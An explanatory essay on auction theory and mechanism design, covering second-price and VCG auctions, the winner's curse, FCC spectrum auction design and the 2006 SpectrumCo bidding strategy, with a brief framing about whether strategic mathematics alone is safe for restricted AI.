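# Auction and mechanism design: when formal theory gave real strategic advantage, and what that implies for restricted AI

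## Auctions, mechanisms and the question they raise about AI

Auction theory is the part of economics that uses mathematics to study how people bid under given rules, who wins, and what the seller earns. It belongs to mechanism design, the theory of choosing rules so that self-interested participants produce the outcome the designer wants. Both matter in practice because so much is now sold by auction, including government bonds, mineral rights, radio frequencies and the advertising space beside search results.

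The mathematical theory of auctions starts with William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), which treated an auction as a game among bidders who do not know one another's valuations. Economists largely ignored it until game theory became established about fifteen years later, according to Maskin's *The Unity of Auction Theory* (2004). Meanwhile, Robert Wilson worked out how to bid for things like oil leases, whose value nobody knows for certain. Around 1980, his student Paul Milgrom, along with Roger Myerson and others, gave the theory its general form. In 1994, the United States sold radio licences using the simultaneous ascending auction, a new format that Milgrom, Wilson and Preston McAfee had proposed. Vickrey shared a Nobel prize in 1996; Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Myerson won in 2007 for mechanism design, Alvin Roth and Lloyd Shapley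 in 2012 for work on matching, and Milgrom and Wilson in 2020 (Teytelboym, Li and colleagues, *Discovering Auctions*, 2021).

### Games, strategies and mechanisms

A game in this literature is any situation with rules in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A strategy is a complete plan for playing. In an auction, it is a rule for choosing a bid based on what the bidder knows, such as that a painting is worth $90 to her.

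An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone. A bidder usually cannot find her equilibrium strategy without a correct idea of what the others will do. A dominant strategy is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the other participants do, so a bidder who has one does not need to predict her rivals' behavior.

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' messages into an outcome and payments. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Nobel Prize's public account of the field, traces the definition to Hurwicz in 1960. An auction is a mechanism whose messages are bids. Maskin thinks much of auction theory's success comes from the fact that an auction theorist can read the rules of the game, whereas someone who models competition between firms has to guess them. How people will behave under those rules may still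 be uncertain.

### Bidding when each bidder knows its own value

Three formats matter most. In an ascending auction the price rises until one bidder is left. In a first-price auction everyone submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A second-price auction also takes sealed bids and also gives the item to the highest bidder, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. (A fourth, the Dutch auction, lowers the price until somebody accepts. Strategically it is the same as a first-price auction, since each bidder simply picks the price at which to call out.)

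Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl want the same item, worth $90 to Ann, $60 to Ben and $30 to Carl. Under second-price rules, honest bids give Ann the item for $60, a gain of $30. Bidding $70 instead would change nothing, because her own bid does not set her price. Bidding $50 would lose her the item and the $30 gain. Ben could win by bidding $95, but he would then pay Ann's $90 for something worth $60 to him. Even if the other bids are dishonest or foolish, Ann wants to win when the highest of them is below $90 and lose when it is above. A bid of $90 achieves both, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy. For the same reason, she should stay in an ascending auction until the price reaches $90. Ben drops out at $60, and she again pays about that.

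A first-price auction is harder. If Ann bids $90 she gains nothing by winning, so she has to shade her bid, and how far depends on what she expects from the others. Vickrey solved the case in which every value is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range. With N bidders, the equilibrium bid is (N−1)/N of one's value, so two-thirds when there are three. Let the range be $0 to $120. If Ben and Carl follow the rule they never bid above $80, and a bid of b (up to $80) beats both of them with probability (b/80)². Ann's expected gain is then (90 − b) × (b/80)², which peaks at b = 60:

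| Ann's bid | Chance of winning | Gain if she wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | 32% | $45 | $14.20 |
| $60 | 56% | $30 | $16.90 |
| $75 | 88% | $15 | $13.20 |
| $90 | 100% | $0 | $0 |

Ann therefore needs to know only what the item is worth to her in the second-price auction, while in the other format she also has to predict how Ben and Carl will bid. Vickrey considered this one of the chief merits of second-price rules, because bidders no longer had to spend effort guessing at the market. But people do not always recognize their dominant strategy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) reports that subjects in laboratory experiments find it more easily in an ascending auction than in a sealed second-price one, although the two are equivalent here in theory.

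### Common values and the winner's curse

Ann, Ben and Carl have private values. Each knows what the item is worth to them, and learning Ben's opinion would not change Ann's. With common values, the item is worth much the same to everyone, but each bidder can only estimate that worth. Oil leases are the standard example. Most real sales mix the two. A buyer's value for a painting depends mostly on how much she likes it, but also on what others would pay her for it later.

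In a common-value auction, where the item is worth the same to every bidder, the winner tends to overpay if everyone bids their own estimate. Suppose a tract is worth $100 million to whichever company drills it. Three companies each estimate its value, and each estimate is equally likely to be $30 million too low, exactly right or $30 million too high, independently of the others. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is too high in 19 of the 27 possible combinations, right in 7 and too low in 1, so it averages $120 million. If each company bids its estimate in a first-price auction, the winner loses $20 million on average. With ten companies, the highest estimate averages about $129 million, so the average loss rises to about $29 million.

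This is the winner's curse. *Auction Research Evolving* (Milgrom, 2021) gives the general form: when estimates are unbiased and higher estimates lead to higher bids, the expected estimate of a winning bidder is at least as great as the true value. In the remedy Wilson worked out in 1969, each bidder considers what the item would be worth if her estimate were the highest, and bases her bid on that lower figure.

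There is good evidence that the winner's curse is real and that information protects against it. Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter studied auctions of American offshore oil tracts in which some bidders already owned a neighbouring tract. In theory, these better-informed neighbours should profit on average while outsiders only break even, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences judges the evidence for that pattern convincing. The neighbours' edge came from geological data. An outsider who knew the theory could avoid overpaying but still wouldn't know how much oil was there.

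Common values also mean that ascending and second-price auctions no longer give the same result. When the remaining bidders see rivals drop out, they learn something about the item, worry less about the winner's curse and bid higher. Milgrom and Robert Weber proved in 1982 that, under a form of positive correlation between bidders' information, an ascending auction earns the seller at least as much on average as a second-price auction, which in turn earns at least as much as a first-price one. For the same reason, a seller does best by committing to publish what it knows, such as test-drilling results.

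### Revenue equivalence

With private values like Ann's, a seller earns the same on average whether the winner pays the highest bid or the second-highest. Suppose three bidders' values fall at random between $0 and $120. The highest value averages $90 and the second-highest $60, so a second-price auction brings in $60 on average. A first-price auction also brings in $60 on average, because the winner bids two-thirds of a value that averages $90.

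Vickrey found this for particular cases, and in 1981 Myerson, and separately John Riley and William Samuelson, showed how general it is. *A Survey of Auction Theory* (Klemperer 2004) states the theorem for a fixed number of risk-neutral buyers, who care only about their average gain. Each buyer has private information drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Any two mechanisms then earn the same expected revenue if, in both, the item always goes to the buyer with the highest value (or, more generally, the highest signal) and a buyer with the lowest possible value or signal expects to gain nothing.

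The proof is short. Let P(v) be the chance that a bidder with value v wins, and S(v) her expected gain. A bidder whose value is higher by a small amount d could copy her bids exactly. She would win as often and pay as much, and each win would be worth d more to her. In equilibrium she must do at least that well, so S rises by at least d × P(v). Running the argument the other way, the rise is at most d × P(v + d). As d shrinks, the slope of S becomes P(v), and so

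S(v) = S(lowest value) + the area under P from the lowest value up to v.

Two mechanisms that always pick the same winner give a bidder with value v the same probability of winning, P(v). If the lowest type gains nothing in either, they also give each type the same expected surplus, S(v). Each type's expected payment, v × P(v) − S(v), is therefore the same in both.

The theorem's result depends on each of its conditions. Risk-averse bidders shade their bids less in a first-price auction, because a slightly higher bid reduces the risk of losing, so the seller earns more. Limited budgets also favour first-price rules. When some bidders are known to be stronger than others, either format can earn more. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that the theorem failed in early laboratory experiments with private values, and that studies of American timber sales were inconclusive. Milgrom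 himself says that the most celebrated theorems in economics, including this one, rest on "deeply unrealistic assumptions". He values them for isolating one force at a time, and warns that anyone who applies them must adapt the design to everything they leave out. The theorem is most useful as a checklist, because changing the format can raise a seller's revenue only if one of the conditions fails.

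### Several items at once: the VCG rule

Second-price rules extend to the sale of many different items. The result is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which also takes its name from Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Bidders report what every package is worth to them. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the greatest total reported value, and each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the others. If x stands for any feasible allocation and y for the one the auctioneer picks, bidder i pays

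pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(y),

which is the most the others could have had without i, less what they get with i there. With a single item this is just the second-highest bid.

Lecture slides by Nisarg Shah work through a case with two games consoles and four people, each of whom gets at most one:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| PS4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

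The best allocation gives A3 the PS4 and A4 the Xbox, for a total of 13. Without A3, the others could get 11 (the Xbox to A4, the PS4 to A1), but with A3 they get 7, so A3 pays the difference of 4. Without A4, the others could get 12, but with A4 they get 6, so A4 pays 6.

Honest reporting is again a dominant strategy. Bidder i's value minus the payment equals the total value of the allocation to everybody, minus a term that i's report cannot affect. Bidder i therefore wants the auctioneer to maximise the true total, and an honest report makes the auctioneer do so.

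Yet sellers rarely use it, and Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* explains why. Suppose a government sells two licences. One company will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while two others will each pay $2 billion for one. The two single-licence companies win and pay zero, because the other bidders would get no more value in total if either winner were absent. If the licences were worth only $0.5 billion to each of these two companies, they would lose by bidding honestly. But if they agreed to bid $2 billion each, they would win both licences for nothing, and one company bidding under two names could do the same. The proof that honest bidding is best covers only a bidder acting alone under one identity, so a close reader can see that it does not rule out gains from collusion or false names. These failures disappear when every bidder regards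 the items as substitutes, but many bidders in spectrum sales do not, since a phone company often wants adjacent regions together.

### Who gains

Strategic leverage is a measurable gain in money, position or control that a party gets by understanding a strategic situation better than others do, or by setting its rules. Auction theory can produce strategic leverage, but it also produces another kind of gain. An example with Ann, Ben and Carl shows the difference.

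If the seller finds a way to make Ann pay $70 instead of $60, the seller makes a designer's gain of $10 at Ann's expense. One common way to get such a gain is to set a good reserve price, which is the lowest price at which the seller will sell. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* points out that whoever has the power to choose an institution can be expected to choose one that suits them.

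The bidder gains instead when Ann learns to pay $50, or when an oil company stops overpaying while its rivals continue to. A bidder can also gain from a slight initial advantage, which Klemperer describes as self-reinforcing in a nearly common-value ascending auction. Rivals who expect one bidder to bid aggressively have more reason to fear the winner's curse, so they bid more cautiously, which lets the favoured bidder be more aggressive still. Similar reasoning influenced the British government when it stopped the broadcaster BSkyB from buying Manchester United. The club received about 7 per cent of the Premier League's television revenue, and officials feared that this stake would let BSkyB shut out other broadcasters.

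The third kind is a gain that all participants share. If bad rules give the item to Ben instead of Ann, they lose $30 of value that Ann and the seller could have divided under better rules. Vickrey expected buyers and sellers to split such gains in most cases, though he found lopsided markets where one side would lose. Resale does not reliably repair a bad allocation. When a buyer's and a seller's values for a piano are both private and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best possible trading rule misses every sale in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 0.25.

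Only the designer's gain and the bidder's gain are advantages over someone else. Real auctions usually combine these with shared gains, so a large revenue figure alone does not show who gained an advantage over whom.

Some researchers propose making AI safer by confining it to mathematics and physical science, without knowledge of how people think and choose. Auction theory's theorems are mathematics, and their proofs need no data about actual people. What governments, companies and bidders have done with them therefore tests whether strategic mathematics is harmless by itself.

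## How the United States designed its spectrum auctions

A radio licence gives its holder the right to transmit on certain frequencies in a certain area. For most of the twentieth century, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues these licences, gave them away. When several applicants wanted the same frequencies, it held a comparative hearing, where each argued that its plan would serve the public best. Hearings were slow, but Milgrom notes that some people liked them because regulators and politicians could use them to press applicants for favours to various interests. Demand for mobile phone licences overwhelmed this system in the early 1980s, when hundreds of nearly identical applications arrived for some small areas. Congress let the FCC award licences by lottery instead.

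Anyone could enter the lotteries, including dentists and flight attendants. Evan Kwerel, the FCC economist who later led the auction project, recalled in a public conversation with Milgrom that the least valuable cellular licences drew about 400,000 applications (Technology Policy Institute, *Beauty Contests to Auctions*, 2024). At best, the winner quickly sold the licence to a phone company; at worst, the winner held it for years while the area went without service.

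In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued for selling spectrum, and in 1985 FCC staff proposed auctions. Broadcasters resisted, apparently because they feared Congress would next charge them for their own frequencies. Brock (2020), in *Sophisticated Economics for Complex Regulatory Reform*, recounts that many leading Republicans favoured auctions and most Democrats opposed them, until Bill Clinton took them up as a way to reduce the deficit. Congress authorised auctions in 1993. Its main goal was efficient and intensive use of the spectrum, and revenue was secondary. It also wanted some licences to go to small businesses, rural phone companies and firms owned by women or members of minorities. The FCC held its first auction in July 1994.

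### Who advised whom

Nobody at the FCC had ever run an auction. Kwerel's small team read the academic literature and published a notice of possible rules, citing papers by Milgrom and others in the footnotes. Phone companies could not tell whether the ideas would help or hurt them, so they called the economists cited. Pacific Bell hired Milgrom and Wilson, and AirTouch Communications hired McAfee. The FCC hired John McMillan, another auction theorist. Charles Plott, an experimental economist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), worked on the project from the autumn of 1993.

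The economists who proposed the winning format were therefore working for companies that planned to bid. Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, leaves it to a more careful historian to check whether the advisers' positions matched their clients' interests, and adds that designers also have professional reasons to want their own designs adopted. In one episode, Milgrom and his client, Pacific Bell, clearly wanted different things. Critics said the format he and Wilson proposed was too complicated to run, and Milgrom wanted to build a working version to prove them wrong. Pacific Bell would not pay for it, so he hired a research assistant with his own money. They built one Excel spreadsheet that took a bidder's bids and rejected any that broke the rules, and another that processed everyone's bids for the auctioneer. Milgrom gave Kwerel a disk with the spreadsheets. The FCC's staff recommended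 the design, and its chairman, Reed Hundt, approved it.

Existing theory helped little with the details of the auction design. It dealt mainly with the sale of one item, while the FCC had thousands of licences to sell, and their values depended on one another. Milgrom and Brock agree that the auction theory of 1993 could not settle what the rules should be.

### How the simultaneous ascending auction works

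Milgrom based the design on the silent auctions held at charity events. Guests write rising bids on a sheet of paper beside each item until a deadline. They can see every price and switch to another item when their favourite gets too expensive. But a guest can wait until the last few seconds to bid, leaving rivals no time to respond, and with billions of dollars at stake, every bidder would do that.

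In the FCC's version, all the licences were on sale together and bidding proceeded in rounds. In each round, companies submitted secret bids on as many individual licences as they liked. A new bid had to beat the standing high bid on that licence by a minimum increment, which the FCC set between 5 and 20 per cent and made larger when bidding was brisk. After each round, the FCC published the bids and gave companies time to study them.

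Under the stopping rule, the auction has no fixed deadline. Every licence stays open until a round passes without a new bid on any licence, so a company that loses the lead in Chicago can always respond there or move to Detroit. McAfee's rival proposal would have closed each licence separately after several rounds without a new bid on it. A company might then have had to give up its second choice before it knew whether it would win its first.

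A stopping rule like this could tempt companies to delay bidding until they had learned from the others' bids. Milgrom's activity rule prevents that. Each licence is weighted by the population of its area, and a company is active on a licence if it holds the high bid or makes a valid new one. In the rule's simplest form, a company that is entitled to bid on areas with 50 million people, but is active on areas with only 30 million, may from then on bid on areas with no more than 30 million people in total. Each company also had five waivers, which let it miss a bid without having its limit reduced.

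Companies could withdraw a high bid, but they had to pay the difference if the licence later sold for less. A company that withdrew a bid of $80 million on a licence that later sold for $65 million owed the FCC $15 million. Every bidder paid a deposit in advance, and the FCC took any penalty from it. In Australia, a bidder had recently abandoned one winning bid after another without paying a penalty. Other rules limited any company to 45 MHz of spectrum in one area and gave favoured bidders credits of 10 to 40 per cent on some licences. The full rules ran to more than 130 pages.

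### When prices clear the market

The first such auctions had already been held when Milgrom worked out a theory of why they should succeed. His main theorem, published in *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (2000), assumes that licences are substitutes for every bidder, so that a rise in the price of some licences never makes a bidder want fewer of the others. It also assumes that everyone bids straightforwardly, which means that in each round they bid for the set of licences that would be most profitable at current prices, without trying to influence those prices. Under these assumptions, the auction ends close to a competitive equilibrium, in which demand for every licence equals supply and the licences go where their total value is highest.

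The reasoning goes like this. Let ε be the minimum increment, the same for every licence, and let p be the standing prices. A licence that a bidder already leads on costs it p, and any other licence costs it p + ε. If Detroit gets more expensive, a bidder leading in Chicago still wants Chicago, because the two are substitutes. Nobody ever regrets a standing bid. So when the bidding stops, each bidder i holds exactly the set Wᵢ that it would choose at the final prices, and for any other set S

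vᵢ(Wᵢ) − p(Wᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(S) − p(S) − ε × (number of licences in S but not in Wᵢ).

If we add this up over all the bidders, for any other way of dividing the licences, the prices cancel. The auction's total value is therefore below the best possible total by at most ε times the number of licences. With ten licences and an increment of $1 million, the loss is at most $10 million.

Straightforward bidding is a reasonable assumption for a small company that cannot move prices much. A large company may do better by bidding on fewer licences than it wants, so that the auction ends sooner and at lower prices.

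The assumption about substitutes caused more worry, because phone companies often want licences that are worth more together. Roth describes a bidder for whom licences A and B are worth $100 million each if it gets both, but only $50 million each alone. A rival wants only one licence and will pay up to $120 million for either. The first bidder should get both, since that creates $200 million of value and splitting them creates only $170 million. Yet no prices lead to that result, because each licence must cost at least $120 million to deter the rival, and the first bidder won't pay $240 million for a pair worth $200 million to it.

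Straightforward bidding can hurt the first bidder here. If it stops when both prices reach $100 million, the rival takes one licence and the first bidder must pay $100 million for the other, which is worth only $50 million alone. If it keeps bidding until the rival gives up, it loses $40 million. This is the exposure problem, the risk of winning only part of a package that is worth buying only as a whole. A bidder who anticipates this may bid timidly or stay away. Roth reports an experiment by the firm Cybernomics in which the auction became less efficient as complementarities between licences grew stronger. Bidders can sometimes manage the risk, as the cable companies' consortium SpectrumCo did in 2006.

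### Three choices that theory did not settle

The designers had to make several major decisions before any of this was proved. In *Progress in Economics*, Alexandrova and Northcott discuss three for which theorists had good arguments on both sides.

One question was whether bidding should be open or sealed. Open bidding eases the fear of the winner's curse and so should raise prices. But it also makes collusion easier, because companies can signal to one another and see who is cooperating. Theorists could describe both effects but could not say which was larger. The designers chose open bidding, and McMillan later called this a judgement but gave little detail about its basis.

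The worry about collusion proved justified. Brock cites a bid of $16,000,483 by the phone company GTE. The last three digits spell GTE on a telephone keypad, and the company used them to signal that it particularly wanted that licence. Other companies ended their bids with the identification number of another licence, sometimes as a threat. In 1997 the FCC stopped this by allowing only bids in preset steps.

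The designers also had to decide whether to sell the licences one after another or all at once. In a sequential sale, a company planning a national network would have to bid for Chicago and Los Angeles without knowing what New York and Boston would cost. A simultaneous sale solves that problem, but nobody knew whether bidders could follow so many licences, whether a clerical error might lead to a lawsuit, or whether the auction would ever finish. The designers chose the simultaneous sale. The stopping rule and the withdrawal penalties dealt with some of the practical objections, and the designers judged the complexity manageable, though they could not be sure.

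The hardest choice was whether to accept bids on packages. A package bid removes the exposure problem, because the bidder wins either all the licences in the package or none. But suppose one company bids 10 for two licences together, and two smaller companies value one licence each at 9. The small companies should win, because together they value the licences at 18. If winners pay what they bid, though, each small company wants the other to put up most of the money needed to beat the package bid. If each bids 4 and waits for the other to go higher, the package bid wins. The designers called this the threshold problem, and it gives national companies an artificial advantage over regional ones.

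The VCG rule from the previous section removes the reason to hold back, so both small companies bid 9. Each then pays only 1, because the other bidders would get a total value of 10 without it and get 9 when it takes part. The government therefore collects 2 for a pair of licences for which another bidder offered 10. Milgrom and Robert Day later studied rules that require the winners together to pay at least what the losers offered, which would be 10 here. These rules no longer guarantee that honest bidding is best, but they are designed to keep the gain from dishonest bidding small.

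Packages are also hard to compute with, because ten licences can form 1,023 packages and a hundred can form more than 10³⁰. Most importantly, nobody knew whether the complementarities were strong enough to justify package bidding. The FCC decided to accept bids on single licences only. In the first auction, engineering knowledge solved the problem without auction theory. The licences were for two-way paging, which needs one frequency for a powerful central transmitter and a quieter one for the small device that answers it, so the FCC sold the frequencies in suitable pairs. It later drew up rules for package bidding, but Milgrom said in 2024 that the United States had made little use of it, unlike Canada and Britain.

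### Plott's laboratory tests

Plott's group ran small auctions in a laboratory as prototypes of the real one. Each participant received a slip of paper stating what the licences were worth to them. Since the experimenters had chosen these values, they could check whether each licence went to the person who valued it most, which nobody can check directly in a real auction.

The early experiments tested broad types of rules, and some of the results surprised the economists. In one format, the price rose continuously and bidders dropped out until one was left. Some people stayed in just to make a rival pay more, although they risked winning something they didn't want. The resulting price bubbles shrank or vanished when the experimenters hid whether rivals were still in. Plott could find no theoretical reason for the difference, because bidders could have acted the same way by guessing what the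 others were doing. He also warned that even if the information was officially hidden, bidders in the same room might still hear the click of a key when someone dropped out.

The experiments also showed that each rule's effect depended on the other rules in force and on how the software worked. Theory could seldom predict these interactions, so Plott's group tested the whole package and retested it after each significant change. Plott (1997), in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*, describes using experiments at every stage, from the first discussion of the rules to the running of the auctions.

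Researchers tested the final system in three ways. First, Caltech students with assigned values bid against each other on the FCC's actual software. The researchers then paid the same students to try to wreck the auction by any trick they could think of, such as withdrawing from the bidding and then starting again, and to keep diaries of what they did. Finally, a separate program repeated all the FCC program's calculations on the data from these auctions, so that the researchers could compare the results and find errors.

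During the first real auction, Plott sat on a committee that advised the FCC on whether to intervene, for instance by speeding up the rounds. His experiments had shown that the time between rounds hardly affected efficiency, so the committee knew that changing it was safe.

### Theorists and experimentalists on the success

McAfee and McMillan wrote in 1996 that the FCC had chosen a new kind of auction over proven ones because theorists predicted it would increase competition and match licences to companies better. They quoted *Fortune* magazine, which had called the result a triumph for game theory. Plott gives much more weight to the tests. He describes a process in which no rule could be trusted until people had bid under it, together with all the other rules and the real software.

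Alexandrova and Northcott find Plott more convincing than McMillan on why the designers' choices were justified. They point out that no model of the time came close to representing the whole auction, and that McMillan's account leaves the crucial judgements unexplained. They use the case to defend a general view of economic models as "open formulas". But the later experiments cannot explain the auction's basic form, because the FCC had already decided on open bidding without packages before Plott's group ran them.

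Each side seems to be right about a different part of the work. Theorists invented the simultaneous format, the stopping rule and the activity rule, which no experiment would have produced, but they did not derive them as theorems. Milgrom got to them by watching guests at charity auctions and asking how a greedy bidder would exploit each rule. Laboratory experiments added knowledge of how people actually behave under the rules, and the designers could have used more of it. According to Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design*, the economists David Porter and Vernon Smith reviewed twelve years of FCC auctions and found that much of the strategic bidding that surprised the agency had turned up many times in experiments.

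### Revenue and efficiency

The FCC held seven auctions between 1994 and 1996, which allocated several thousand licences and raised about $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected. Governments have since used versions of the same rules to sell more than $100 billion of spectrum in the United States and more than $300 billion worldwide, by Milgrom's count.

These sums show that the licences were valuable and that selling them is better than giving them away, but not how much of the money came from good design, because nobody knows what a simpler auction would have raised. Brock notes that the FCC kept rules that lowered its revenue because it wanted more competition among phone companies, and he thinks consumers gained far more than the Treasury lost. Some winning bids were also never paid in full. In one auction the FCC let winners pay by instalments, and all the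 major bidders defaulted and declared bankruptcy.

The auctions' main goal was efficiency, and the evidence that they achieved it is indirect. Similar licences sold for similar prices, as they should in a working market. Many companies assembled neighbouring licences, so the exposure problem cannot have been crippling. Winners resold few licences in the following years, which suggests that most licences had gone to companies that wanted to keep them.

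Plott's colleagues also argued from laboratory auctions they had run before the real one, with the same rules, a similar number of licences and their best guesses about values. Prices in the real auction followed much the same path as in the laboratory, where the outcome was known to be efficient. This is good evidence that nothing went badly wrong, but weaker evidence that the licences went to the best users, because the laboratory values were partly guesses and an inefficient auction might produce a similar path.

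Buyers can also overpay in an efficient auction. Roth traced a paging licence that sold for $80 million in 1994. Its owner sold it for $20 million in 1999, and soon afterwards it sold for under $3.6 million in a liquidation. Paging was a new technology, and bidders could not have known what would become of it, whatever the auction format.

### The incentive auction of 2016–17

By 2010 smartphones needed far more spectrum, while fewer people were watching television with an antenna. In 2012 Congress let the FCC buy frequencies back from television stations and sell them to phone companies. The FCC hired Milgrom to assemble a team, which included the economist Ilya Segal and the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown.

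The plan combined two auctions. In the reverse auction, stations competed to give up their frequencies for the lowest payment, and in the forward auction, phone companies bid for what the stations gave up. Phone companies needed the same channels cleared across the country, so the stations that stayed on air had to fit into the remaining channels without interfering with each other. There were about 2,400 stations and about 130,000 pairs that could not share a channel. Deciding whether a given group of stations fits is a version of the graph-colouring problem, which involves colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In the worst case, the time every known method needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. Finding the cheapest set of stations to buy is harder still, so an auction that required the exact best solution, as VCG does, was not feasible.

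The team chose a descending clock auction. Each station gets a high initial offer, which falls round by round. An owner who rejects an offer leaves the auction and stays on air. Before cutting a station's offer, the computer checks whether there would still be room on the air for that station alongside those that have already left the auction. If there isn't, the offer stops falling and the station sells at that price.

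Suppose three stations interfere with one another and only two channels remain. The stations are worth $80 million, $60 million and $40 million to their owners, and the FCC's offer for each starts at $100 million and falls. The first owner leaves the auction at $80 million and takes one channel, and the second leaves at $60 million and takes the other. There is no room for the third station, so the FCC buys it for about $60 million. The FCC has bought the least valuable station without having to calculate which set of stations would be cheapest to buy.

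An owner can easily see what to do. Someone whose station is worth $60 million should keep accepting offers above that amount, since they can still leave if the offer falls below it. Leaving earlier gives up a possible profit, and staying in after that point can only bring a loss. Owners do not need to predict what others will do or understand the channel-packing problem. Another advantage over VCG is that no group of owners can coordinate their bids so that all of them gain.

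All this depended on the computer running the same check many times, quickly. Milgrom needed each check to take a minute or less, but when Leyton-Brown began, the median check took over five minutes. Leyton-Brown's laboratory used about 2,000 processors to generate groups of stations that might come up in the auction, and used machine learning to tune the method to them. The median time fell to a seventh of a second. Milgrom says he based the auction design on the expectation that Leyton-Brown would succeed. When a check ran out of time, the auction could leave that station's offer unchanged.

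The auction cleared 84 MHz of television spectrum. The FCC paid $10.1 billion to the stations that gave up their frequencies and sold 83 per cent of the cleared spectrum for $19.8 billion, nearly twice as much. Simulations by Milgrom, Leyton-Brown and others later indicated that the result was highly efficient and that the stations received much less than they would have under VCG. The designers were assessing their own work. Their comparison with VCG is also an estimate, because they had to infer the stations' values from bids in the real auction, whereas the $19.8 billion is what phone companies actually bid.

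### What the FCC uses in 2026

The FCC has moved towards ascending clock auctions. In the 1994 format, bidders name their own prices. In a clock auction, the FCC announces a price for each category of licence, bidders say how many they want at that price, and the FCC raises the price in any category where demand exceeds supply.

The FCC's legal authority to hold auctions lapsed in 2023. Neenan (2026) reports in *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion* that Congress permitted one sale as an exception and has since restored the authority. That sale, Auction 113, ran from 2 to 23 June 2026 and is the latest to produce a result. It offered 200 mobile licences left over from a 2014 auction because winners had defaulted or withdrawn their bids. The FCC used a format it calls "clock-1", described in the Federal Register (2025), in which each category contains a single licence,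 so each licence has its own clock.

Seventeen bidders qualified, and after 72 rounds seven of them had won all 200 licences for a total of $3.57 billion. Verizon bid $3.16 billion for 82 licences, while T-Mobile got 102 for $278 million, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction*. A company that withdraws a bid owes the difference between that bid and the eventual price, but licences that went unsold in the 2014 auction had no eventual price until this sale. The FCC announced in *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026) that it could now calculate what companies owed for withdrawing bids on those licences.

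The next large sale covers 160 MHz in the Upper C-band. Bidding starts on 27 April 2027, according to Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*. The FCC proposed that bidders first compete for interchangeable blocks in a clock auction, with a separate phase afterwards to assign specific frequencies. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the FCC also proposed to keep bidding anonymous, as in other recent auctions. Companies would still learn from price movements, but they would find it harder to send each other messages like the one GTE put in its bid.

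## How one bidder saved a billion dollars in the 2006 spectrum auction

In August 2006 the FCC opened Auction 66, a sale of 1,122 licences for new mobile phone and data services. It attracted 168 bidders, and the winning bids totalled $13.9 billion. One of the biggest winners was SpectrumCo, a newcomer with no network of its own. It was a consortium of Comcast, Time Warner Cable, other cable companies and the phone company Sprint Nextel. SpectrumCo spent $2.38 billion on licences covering 91 per cent of the American population. The established phone companies paid one and a half times as much for the same amount of spectrum per person.

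Milgrom, who had helped invent the auction format, advised SpectrumCo on how to bid, along with the economists Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin. In *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions*, Bulow, Levin and Milgrom (2009) estimate that SpectrumCo saved more than $1.1 billion. Their paper is the fullest account of what happened, but they are describing the results of their own advice.

### Two newcomers

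A company that wanted to compete with Verizon or T-Mobile needed spectrum in every large city. Two consortia, SpectrumCo and Wireless DBS, hoped to get it. The satellite television companies DirecTV and EchoStar had formed Wireless DBS. Electronic Design reported that Wireless DBS paid a deposit of close to $1 billion, against just over $637 million from SpectrumCo. SpectrumCo's advisers thought that the two had similar resources and that at most one could succeed.

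The FCC had divided the 90 MHz on sale into six bands and cut up the map differently for different bands:

| Band | Spectrum | Licences |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 MHz | 734 small local areas |
| B and C | 20 and 10 MHz | 176 medium-sized areas in each |
| D, E and F | 10, 10 and 20 MHz | 12 large regions in each |

Six regional licences were enough to cover the contiguous states, so the regional bands looked like the safest way to build a national network.

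Companies compare prices by the MHz-pop, which is one MHz of spectrum covering one person. A 20 MHz licence for an area with a million people has 20 million MHz-pops, so at $0.45 each it costs $9 million.

### The exposure problem

The exposure problem is severe for a company that needs a national network. The company cannot tell whether it can afford one until the bidding is nearly over, so it can quit too early or too late. Reselling unwanted licences is a poor remedy, because the last rival to drop out, which offered almost as much, may since have spent its money elsewhere and knows that nobody else offered more.

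Bulow and colleagues explain the problem with two licences, A and B. A newcomer will pay up to 10 for the pair and nothing for either alone. It has one rival for each licence. A's rival will drop out at a price equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and B's rival anywhere from 0 to 6. If the newcomer buys both licences whatever they cost, it pays 5 + 3 = 8 on average and makes an average profit of 2. It can do better by quitting if the prices rise too high.

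Suppose B sells first. Once the newcomer has paid for B, it can't get that money back, so A is worth the full 10 to it and it will buy A, at an average price of 5. Winning B is therefore worth 5, and the newcomer should stop bidding for B at that price. It then avoids buying B in the one case in six in which B costs more than 5. In that case it would have paid an average of 5.5 for B and another 5 for A, losing 0.5. Its expected profit rises to 2 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 2.08.

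If A sells first, winning it is worth 7 to the newcomer, because B will then cost 3 on average. The newcomer therefore quits at 7 and avoids buying in the 30 per cent of cases where A costs more. In those cases the pair would have cost an average of 8.5 + 3 = 11.5, a loss of 1.5. The newcomer's expected profit from bidding this way is 2.45.

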